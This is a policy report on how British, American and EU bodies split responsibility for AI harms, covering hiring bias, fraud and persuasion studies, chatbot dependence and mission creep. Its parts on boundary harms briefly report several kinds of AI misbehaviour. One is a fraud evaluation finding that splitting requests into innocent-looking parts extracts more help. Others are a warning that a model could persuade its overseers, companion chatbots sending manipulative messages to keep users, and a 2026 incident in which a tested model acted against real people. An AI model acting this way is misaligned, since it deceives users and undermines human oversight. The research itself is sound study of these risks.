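In a March 2023 white paper, the British government gave existing regulators the job of dealing with AI harms. They were to apply five principles, including fairness and a way to contest decisions, within the powers they already had. The government chose to regulate how AI is used, and created no regulator for the companies that build the models.

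| Regulator | Harms it can act on | Reach over a model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Data protection** | Unfair or unlawful use of personal data | Yes, where the developer handles personal data |
| **Equality** | Discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies | Doubtful |
| **Communications** | Illegal content, and harm to children online | Only for online services that the law covers |
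| **Financial** | Unfair treatment of financial firms' customers | Mostly through the firms that buy the model |
| **Competition** | Anti-competitive conduct, misleading sales practices | Yes, but only on these subjects |

These powers leave gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) pointed out that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment. It also recommended that the government define AI safety broadly. The technology secretary later said his department was dealing with bias in other ways, but that statement gave none of these regulators new powers.

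They also have much less money for technical skill than the AI Security Institute. In February 2024 the government promised regulators a total of £10 million to build their knowledge of AI, less than a sixth of what the institute now receives each year. Four of the five share research through a joint forum, but the equality regulator, which has the clearest role in cases of bias, is not a member.

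Access is weaker still, since none of the five has a general right to examine a frontier model before release. Even the AI Security Institute needs companies' consent. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that testers could usually send prompts to a model but could not inspect its training data, where an investigator might look for the source of a bias. According to MLex, the think tank set out tests for a British AI bill in 2025, one of which was what powers regulators would have to intervene. Parliament had not passed such a law by late 2026.

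### American agencies and the states

Three federal agencies could deal with much of the harm the US institute leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) against discrimination at work, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) against abuses in lending. Since 2025, these agencies' priorities have changed more than their powers.

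The most important change concerns disparate impact, the legal term for a rule that treats everyone alike but harms one group more. For example, an employer that interviews only recent graduates will turn away most older applicants, even though its rule doesn't mention age. Bias in AI usually takes this form, because few companies would deliberately program their software to reject older people. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That September the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone, and in November the CFPB proposed to stop applying it to lending. People can still sue, but without the help of an agency that can demand a company's records.

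The FTC has gone further and challenged state laws against biased AI. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, it argued that Colorado's AI law appears to make companies alter their models' output to suit the state's "ideological objectives". Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC reasons that a company may do so if it quietly makes a model less accurate to avoid unequal results. On this reasoning, federal law would override a state law that required this. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation of AI* (2026) explains that ordinary hallucinations would not count as deception, because they come from technical limits. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that obeying a state law would be no defence, though a company could comply with federal law by clearly disclosing what it had done.

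The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked the FTC to drop the idea, arguing that the agency has no authority to override state law (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). The FTC's argument also assumes that more equal results are less accurate, which is only sometimes true. If a hiring tool wrongly marks down capable older applicants, correcting the error makes it both fairer and more accurate.

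Colorado had already weakened its law. The 2024 version would have made companies assess and manage the risk of discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state replaced the law in May. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the new version, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when software helps decide whether they get a job or a loan, explain a refusal within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The privacy group EPIC said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

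Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

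Congress could override state AI laws, but has not. The most detailed proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years it would stop states from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, objected that this would keep states from responding to new harms, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

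In July the two members introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing it so that more protective state laws would stay in force. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported in September that a vote on AI regulation was unlikely soon. The Democrats take control of the House in January. Neither proposal would stop a state from enforcing its discrimination laws against an employer.

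### The EU's AI Office

The European Union comes closest to covering both models and their uses. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. National authorities supervise most of the products that use them.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

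The Act defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The stricter tier therefore resembles the British institute's founding mandate, which covered many kinds of harm but mainly frontier models. In practice the priorities are narrower, because the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 names only four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, though developers are supposed to consider other risks to fundamental rights.

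The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules for particular uses are further behind. The Act classes recruitment, credit scoring and several other uses as high-risk, and will require companies to manage risks, check their data and keep a human in charge. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Until then, under the Act, the EU can ask developers more about their models than it can ask most employers about how they use them.

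### A recruitment tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose a retailer buys a hiring tool from a software company, which built it on another company's frontier model. A 58-year-old accountant applies for a job at the retailer and is rejected within minutes. It later emerges that the tool passed far fewer applicants over 50 than younger ones with similar experience.

Any of the three companies could be at fault. The retailer may have set the tool to prefer recent graduates, the seller may have tuned it on records of past hires who were mostly young, or the model may treat an old graduation date as a sign of weak computer skills. An investigator could find out by testing applications that differ only in their dates. Running them through the model alone, then the seller's tool, then the tool with the retailer's settings would show at which stage the dates start to affect the results. But the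 investigator would need all three companies to cooperate, or the power to compel them.

| | Employer | Tool's seller | Model's developer | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Equality and data protection regulators; tribunals | Data protection regulator | Data protection regulator, on personal data only | Between seller and developer |
| **United States** | EEOC, states, courts | Mainly states and courts | No agency with a clear duty | At the federal agencies, then at the developer |
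| **European Union** | National equality and data protection bodies; courts | Data protection bodies; AI Act authorities from December 2027 | AI Office | At the high-risk rules, until December 2027 |

The employer is the easiest to investigate, because all three jurisdictions forbid age discrimination in hiring. However, British and EU law allow employers to justify some unequal treatment by age, and American federal law protects only people aged 40 or over. Often the hardest step is noticing the discrimination, because each applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot compare it with the others. From Colorado's new notices, applicants will learn that software played a part, but not how it treated everyone else.

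Britain has shown that a regulator can scrutinise sellers of AI tools. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published the results of audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations. But its powers depend on the use of personal data. Equality law covers a company that helps someone else discriminate only if the company does so knowingly, and a seller unaware of its tool's bias could deny that it did.

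In the United States, a job applicant has brought a discrimination case that a federal agency might have brought. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked more than 100 applications before employers considered them (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported his legal theory in 2024, before the agency's priorities changed. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim.

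Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims. Workday, which denies discriminating, had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the case. The judge called that argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. Three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the tools were biased.

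The case may not help anyone hold the model's developer liable. In 2024 the judge allowed it to proceed partly because employers had allegedly handed Workday the job of screening applicants. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model has not taken on that job. The FTC could act if the developer had made false claims about its model, but not just because the model disadvantaged older people. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skill to test the model, but bias is outside its focus.

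The EU has designed a way around this obstacle. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, a national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the underlying model that the authority cannot get itself. The Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. Britain and the United States have nothing comparable. But the arrangement depends on the high-risk rules, so it will be of little use to the accountant before December 2027. Until then, an applicant in the EU has to rely on older discrimination and data protection law. Under discrimination law, the employer must disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown good grounds to suspect it.

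### How an institute can help regulators

An institute can give regulators some of the skill they lack, and occasionally access, without taking responsibility for discrimination. The easiest way is to share tests. Its model-testing staff could write the experiment with graduation dates once, and regulators could then run it on any hiring tool they were investigating. Obernolte said at a hearing, according to MeriTalk, that the US institute's evaluations are essential to a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". His draft bill would have the institute produce resources to help other agencies run their own evaluations and meet with those agencies twice a year to exchange methods. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the same hearing that the institute should focus on standards.

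In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested starting with systems the government was already trying out, such as Red Box, an AI assistant for officials. That would let the AI Security Institute and regulators practise with a real product and its users without first getting a company's permission.

Lending staff would help more with a difficult investigation. An engineer who spent six months at the equality regulator could show its lawyers which records to demand and how to tell a faulty model from a faulty setting. Two secondments at a time would take about 2% of the AI Security Institute's technical staff. The institute would also learn from them what evidence a tribunal accepts.

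The other method is referral. Testers who are studying something else may notice that a model ranks older job applicants lower, and they need to know whom to tell. The American draft would let the institute refer problems found in compulsory audits to the attorney general or to the agency with authority over the subject. But those audits cover catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They would be unlikely to reveal age bias in hiring.

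Voluntary testing might reveal the problem, but the draft would forbid any government to use information that companies share with the institute to regulate them. Companies would probably share more on those terms, but a regulator might never learn of a problem the institute had found. As a compromise, the institute could suggest a test for the regulator to run on the released product. The regulator could then gather its own evidence, and the company's confidential information would stay with the institute. The law would have to allow this explicitly, since even a suggestion might count as using what the company had shared.

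### Who is responsible for lost jobs?

Very few public bodies have legal power over job losses. If a company lawfully replaces 200 call-centre workers with an AI system, regulators have no offence to investigate. Employment law may require notice, consultation or redundancy pay, but no agency is responsible for limiting the total number of jobs AI eliminates. Governments respond mainly through training, benefits and taxes, and they need good information to do this.

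Statistical agencies collect most of the data on AI and work. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts and projects employment by occupation. Britain's Office for National Statistics also surveys businesses, and in January 2026 the government announced a unit on AI and the future of work. Eurostat collects figures on AI use across the EU, and the EU agency Eurofound studies working conditions. These sources can show that an industry is using more AI and employing fewer people, but they cannot easily show that one caused the other.

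The 2026 House draft would add much more detail:

- **Layoff notices.** American employers must already give notice of many mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the notice would have to describe the AI, estimate its share of the job losses and say what retraining the employer had offered.
- **Forecasts.** The Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations and forecast employment in each over two, four and eight years.
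- **Job changes.** The Census Bureau would try to show which occupations people leave and which they enter.
- **Company data.** Developers and employers could volunteer anonymous data on how workers use AI, which the government could not use for enforcement.
- **A research hub.** The Labor Department would study AI's effects on workers and plan for different scenarios, with no new money.

The forecasts are the most unusual idea, because the department would have to publish a score for their accuracy. Each forecast would normally give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, such as a fall of 5% to 30% in the number of paralegals. If the forecasters judge their uncertainty well, the true figure should be inside the range about 60% of the time.

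The layoff notices would be harder to trust. An employer would only need to make a good-faith estimate, and companies have reason to exaggerate AI's role to impress investors or to play it down to avoid criticism.

None of this would give an agency power to prevent job losses, and the draft calls only for a study of a programme to help workers adjust quickly. The House Democrats' commission on AI refused to support the draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a bill about audits and transparency reports, so the Act appears to leave the labour proposals for later.

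The draft would authorise $18 million over five years for the employment forecasts, compared with $100 million a year for the institute. It would also link the two by having NIST, the institute's parent agency, offer prizes for tests of how well AI can do the tasks in particular jobs, to improve forecasts of what workers will need. Testers with early access to models could run these tests before release, so the Labor Department would not have to wait for layoffs to appear in its statistics.

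## Which harms do not fit on either side of the line?

A government can pass responsibility for some harms to other bodies only if people agree which harms those are. An engineered virus clearly belongs with an AI safety institute, and a lender's unfair software with a financial regulator. Many other cases are boundary harms, which people can reasonably class as either security threats or everyday damage to society.

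Suppose two lonely people each get affectionate messages from a chatbot every night. A criminal runs one chatbot and will soon ask for money. The other is a companion app with a monthly subscription. The messages could be almost identical, and both people could end up poorer and more isolated. But Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models help with romance scams as part of its work on crime, while it studies attachment to companion apps as a social effect.

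### Five tests for deciding what belongs

Ministers, institutes and their critics have used at least five tests to sort harms:

- Severity: how much damage could the harm do, and to how many people?
- Reversibility: can anyone put things right afterwards?
- Perpetrator: does someone cause the harm on purpose?
- Frontier capability: do the most advanced models make the harm possible, or much worse?
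- Secret knowledge: do testers need information that only governments hold?

The AI Security Institute uses versions of two of these tests when it chooses research subjects. Besides severity, it considers whether the most advanced capabilities make a risk particularly bad and whether a government-backed research body is the best one to deliver a solution. This last condition is looser than a need for secrets, since legal powers could also be a reason to involve government. The perpetrator test comes mainly from the press release announcing the institute's new name, in which every example was something people do deliberately.

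The table applies the five tests to five boundary harms. The entries are judgements, and better evidence could change several of them.

| Harm | Severe? | Hard to reverse? | Deliberate? | Needs a frontier model? | Needs secret knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Child abuse images and sexualised deepfakes** | Yes, for each victim | Yes, because copies spread | Yes | No | No, but testing may need legal permission |
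| **Fraud** | Mostly in total | Sometimes | Yes | Not for the text-based scams tested so far | Rarely |
| **Political persuasion** | Possibly | Partly, since much of the effect fades | Sometimes | No | No |
| **Emotional dependence on chatbots** | For some users | Unclear | Usually not | No | No, but company data would help |
| **Unreliable AI in essential services** | Yes, at worst | Depends on the failure | No | No | Sometimes |

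None of the five harms passes every test, whereas a biological weapon built with a frontier model's help would pass them all. The tests also conflict. A mandate based on the worst possible outcome would put unreliable essential services first and might leave out abuse images, while one that required a perpetrator would do the reverse.

Even under a single test, severity, fraud can fall on either side of the line, depending on whether one looks at each crime or at the total. If a scam takes £500 from each victim, no single case is a matter for a national security body, but if it reaches a million people, they lose £500 million.

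### Why Britain's institute took up abuse images

The institute gained a criminal misuse team when it changed its name. The team's work included child sexual abuse partly because AI was changing the crime so quickly. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, says its analysts identified 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most extreme legal category.

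The IWF cautions in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, but an increase of more than 260 times is hard to attribute to better searching. The increase came as open-source video models became much more widely available, so the problem does not come mainly from frontier models.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) disputes the view that synthetic images are less harmful because they may show no real victim. Offenders have used AI to make sexual images of children who had not previously been abused, to create new images of known survivors, and to groom and blackmail children. The images also take up police time, because officers have to work out which ones show a real child in danger.

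The law gave the institute another reason to get involved. Creating or possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal in Britain in every context, so a developer could not ask its own model for an abuse image to test its safeguards. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes legislation, introduced in November 2025, to let the government authorise a few organisations to run such tests under strict conditions. The institute helped shape the legislation and agreed to work with the Home Office on the conditions. It also wrote a safety protocol with Thorn, a child protection organisation, for developers and for websites that host models.

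The work therefore needed government, even though it required no secret knowledge. It also suited an institute that already tested safeguards against other kinds of misuse. Ministers could include it without much political risk, since almost nobody defends the people who make these images.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

European Union lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban apps that make sexualised deepfakes of adults or children, after a global outcry over nude images that people had made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through the European Parliament, said the apps harm "real people, overwhelmingly women".

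The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 through new provisions in Article 5 of the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. It covers apps designed to undress people in photographs. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies also may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from making such images.

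This second rule could apply to a general-purpose image generator whose developer never intended it to produce nudes. Somebody then has to judge whether its safeguards are reasonable, which is close to what the British institute does when it tries to get past a model's defences. Even after lawmakers have decided that a harm matters enough to ban, authorities need technical testers to enforce the ban.

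### What the fraud tests found

Fraud is broader than abuse images, and AI can help with it in more ways. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* identifies three developments that worry the institute: realistic fake audio and video, models that can plan a scheme using web searches, and agents that could run scams without supervision. The institute also measures planning and agents for other reasons, so work on fraud uses skills it already has.

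The main results so far are fairly reassuring. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests of 14 text-based models. The tests covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Testers posed as amateurs, skilled individuals and organised groups, and made requests over several steps, as a criminal would. Law enforcement experts helped write the marking scheme, which assessed whether an answer was ready to use and whether it offered more than a basic web search would.

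Of the answers, 88.5% scored low on readiness for use and 67.5% scored low on information. Only 5–7% looked ready to use or contained specialist insight, and nearly all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. Larger and newer models were not generally more helpful to fraudsters. The full paper, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), adds that splitting a request into innocent-looking parts got more help than asking openly or using a jailbreak.

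Fraud is a poor fit for an institute that concentrates on frontier models, because the most helpful models in the study were the ones without safeguards, and many of those are free to download. An institute that covers fraud may therefore have to test a wider range of models than it does for cyberattacks. However, the study left out images, audio and video, and a cloned voice may help a fraudster much more than a well-written email.

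### How persuasive are chatbots?

The institute's largest published study of a boundary harm, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers came from the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and *Science* published the study in December 2025.

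Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, then chatted with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. A typical chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Across the conditions tested, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. A chat with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word argument written by the same model. One month after chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

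The researchers also wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. They trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then sent the person that reply. This method is listed in the table as "choosing the most persuasive reply".

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten times more computing power in training** | +1.6 points | Better in models with identical later training; mixed among leading models |
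| **March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version** | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| **Telling the model to use facts and evidence** | +2.3 points | From 78% to 62% accurate, for the newer GPT-4o |
| **Choosing the most persuasive reply (open-source models)** | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| **Tailoring arguments to the person** | +0.4 points | Not reported |

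Tailoring had a surprisingly small effect, given that many people worry about models that exploit what they know about each voter. The number of checkable claims mattered much more, and models that made more of them tended to be more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 in a conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

But many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used an AI model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first, and that almost 30% of the claims it produced would be inaccurate.

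When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself does not seem to be what persuades people. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims, and start using weaker ones.

Selecting replies also made a small open-source model, which could run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore have a persuasive chatbot without access to a frontier model. It is less clear that voters would talk to it. The participants were paid volunteers in a survey, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot. The institute also noted little evidence that anyone was using such systems to manipulate people on a large scale.

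*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of experiments comparing AI with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

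The donation result makes it harder to separate persuasion from other harms, because one set of experiments provides evidence about elections, crime and human oversight. A model that can get strangers to give money to a charity might also get them to give it to a fraudster. The researchers also point out that a model with bad aims could try to persuade the people who check its work, which would be a form of loss of control.

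### Is this misinformation research under another name?

To some extent it is. The researchers rated the truth of hundreds of thousands of political claims, and American Republicans objected to that kind of work when they accused agencies of censorship. The institute's founding paper also put persuasion and disinformation side by side. The institute now files the work under "human influence", a less contentious name.

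The researchers, however, examined what models do when told to persuade, not what citizens write to one another. They chose positions from both left and right and mainly measured how far opinions moved, which does not depend on who was correct. A government would need much the same experiment to find out whether a hostile state could sway an election.

Another of the institute's studies is harder to distinguish from misinformation research. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes a survey of nearly 2,500 voters and two randomised trials. In the week before the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, used a chatbot to research election topics. In a trial that compared chatbots with ordinary internet searches, the two methods had almost the same effect, increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones. The institute acknowledged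 that other studies had found more worrying effects.

The institute published an account of this work in September 2025, seven months after ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The study did not break that promise, because ministers had not mentioned misinformation. But it shows that a security mandate can cover a lot, depending on how staff classify the work. The American institute would have found such a study much harder to justify that year, when the White House was telling its parent agency to remove references to misinformation from its guidance.

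The EU has been more open about treating influence over people as a severe risk. Its code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Harmful manipulation can include the use of a chatbot to manipulate voters.

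ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists major accidents, threats to critical sectors and damage to democratic processes among the other harms that developers should consider. Developers have to work out how each systemic risk they identify could happen in practice. Unreliable essential services could belong among these other harms, and political persuasion could belong in either group.

Whoever applies the code must make a difficult judgement about what counts as "harmful". Few people would call it manipulation when a chatbot changes someone's mind with accurate evidence, but the British experiments measured this kind of persuasion and manipulation together. To separate them, a tester would have to decide which methods are unfair, or which claims are false enough to matter, and that would soon reopen the argument about who judges political speech.

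### What the institute has found about emotional reliance

Emotional dependence on chatbots is further from the usual idea of security. In the institute's representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. These figures measure how common such use is, but not how often it does harm, and many users report good experiences.

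To look for signs of dependence, staff studied how a Reddit community of about 2.5 million people devoted to Character.AI, a companion app where users talk to invented characters, reacted when the service stopped working. During one outage, people posted more than 30 times as often as usual. Many described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they had lost sleep or neglected their responsibilities.

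This evidence is suggestive at best. People complain online when any popular service fails, and those who join a forum about companions are probably more attached to them than most users. The symptoms in the posts are also self-reported, not diagnosed. Still, users of a failed banking app would be unlikely to describe something like withdrawal.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports controlled experiments that separately measure distress at separation, how much people tell the AI about themselves, how much they rely on it, and whether they feel it understands them. Someone could feel understood by the AI without being distressed when the service closes, so a single figure for "dependence" would hide important differences.

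Researchers elsewhere have described how the attachment can grow. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users recalled companions that claimed to need them, called the relationship irreplaceable, or made their love depend on how much the user put into the relationship. Some users went back because they felt responsible for the companion's feelings. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found emotional dependence alongside harm in the relationship 25 times, the third most frequent combination in the study. One participant felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. In such cases, loneliness may have led to the dependence rather than resulted from it.

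When an AI companion sends manipulative messages that make it hard for users to leave, it is hard to say whether the harm has a perpetrator. The company chose to release the companion and may profit when users stay, but it may never have intended the messages. If a person sent the same messages to get money, police might investigate a romance scam.

The institute justifies studying dependence partly by arguing that one-sided bonds leave people open to manipulation, which connects dependence to fraud and political influence. It also says that it studies social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones. The link with manipulation is plausible, but the link with capability is weaker because people can become attached to a fairly simple chatbot that remembers their name and always replies kindly.

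### When nobody meant any harm

In the week the institute was renamed, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected to the perpetrator test, arguing that a focus on deliberate misuse neglects systems that go wrong. The group, which lobbied for AI safety measures in Washington, compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It warned that AI could malfunction in water management, electricity grids or financial markets, with devastating results.

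The group also pointed out that English separates "safety", which covers faults, from "security", which usually implies an attacker. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. A government that changes "safety" to "security" in an institute's English name can therefore seem to have dropped accidents from its mandate, even if it did not mean to.

The objection was soon out of date as a description of the British institute. Ten days after the announcement, ministers confirmed that risks from the models themselves were still part of the institute's work. That May, its research agenda listed overreliance on AI, unstable markets caused by interacting agents, danger to health from unreliable outputs, AI embedded in critical infrastructure, and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* argues that the greatest risks from new technologies usually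 come from how people deploy and adopt them.

The objection is, however, a strong criticism of the test. A strict perpetrator test would have excluded loss of control, which is one of the institute's main concerns but may involve no malicious person. It would also have excluded the 2026 incident in which a model that the institute was testing took actions against real people and organisations, because nobody meant any harm. The test can also be hard to apply during an incident. A hospital whose AI system starts giving wrong doses may not know for days whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

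The institute's evidence on essential services is still thin. Its staff examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that let AI agents work with financial services, and sorted them into five levels by how much the agents could do alone. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as moving cryptocurrency, rather than only read data. The listings show that these tools exist, but not that banks use them or that the tools fail.

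An institute would struggle to test for this kind of failure on its own. Suppose 40 water companies use the same model to set chemical doses, and an update makes it misread one type of sensor. Tests before release might show how often the model makes such mistakes. But whether anyone drinks unsafe water would depend on the alarms, backup systems and staff on duty, and the companies and their regulator know far more about those than the institute does.

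## What happened when other agencies widened or narrowed their missions?

Many arguments for a narrow mandate rest on the fear that an agency will keep taking on work until it does its original job badly. This gradual spread is called mission creep, a phrase American newspapers first used in 1993 about the United Nations operation in Somalia. Governments widened and narrowed agencies' missions long before AI safety institutes existed, so there is some evidence on whether the fear is justified.

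### Why agencies neglect some of their jobs

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the everyday work it most depends on. Duties that do not fit the culture tend to suffer. For example, staff at the US Social Security Administration were proud of getting pensions to older people on time, and even welcomed longer opening hours. Congress then made the agency responsible for disability benefits, which required staff to judge whether each applicant was disabled. Morale collapsed and the agency missed its deadlines.

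A policy consultant who writes as davekasten concludes from the book that agencies mostly want to keep doing what they already do and may refuse extra money and power. The FBI did not want funding to pursue drug trafficking, which it could never "solve" as it could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

If this is right, politicians cause much mission creep, and an agency is more likely to formally accept a new duty and then neglect it. The UK institute's early record on societal impacts fits this pattern.

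An agency is most likely to neglect a goal that competes with its other work and is also hard to measure, according to *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009). The paper's main example is the US Forest Service, which began by protecting water supplies and producing timber. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 required it to give weight to wildlife, recreation and scenery as well. Timber is easy to count, but rare animals are hard to find and people disagree about what makes a view beautiful. The service kept increasing timber production through the 1980s and was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which lived in the old forests it was cutting. In a 1990 survey, its employees said it was heavily focused on timber. But Congress and President Reagan were also pressing for more timber, so the service was partly doing what politicians wanted.

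Biber also explains why a focused mission can help an agency recruit. Governments often pay less than companies, so they attract people partly by offering work those people believe in. AI safety institutes also struggle to match company pay, and a clear purpose probably helps them recruit. But that purpose does not have to be preventing catastrophe, since other specialists might accept lower pay to work against discrimination.

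### How measurable work crowds out the rest

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of the measurement problem. It begins with the idea of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

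In a simple version of the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer cannot observe this effort directly and sees only an imperfect measure of each result. The worker's pay is:

wage = β + α₁(t₁ + e₁) + α₂(t₂ + e₂)

Here β is a fixed salary, α₁ and α₂ are the rates of reward for each task, and e₁ and e₂ are random measurement errors. The worker's cost of effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total attention. If α₁ is larger than α₂, moving an hour from the second task to the first raises expected pay by α₁ − α₂ and adds no cost. The worker will therefore spend every hour on the first task.

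The employer could reward the second task more, but if that task is measured poorly, the worker's pay will depend partly on luck. If the measurement errors are independent, the cost of this risk is ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors. If the second variance is nine times the first, rewarding the second task at the same rate as the first costs nine times as much in risk.

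When nobody can measure the second task at all, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary and rely on the effort people make willingly. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

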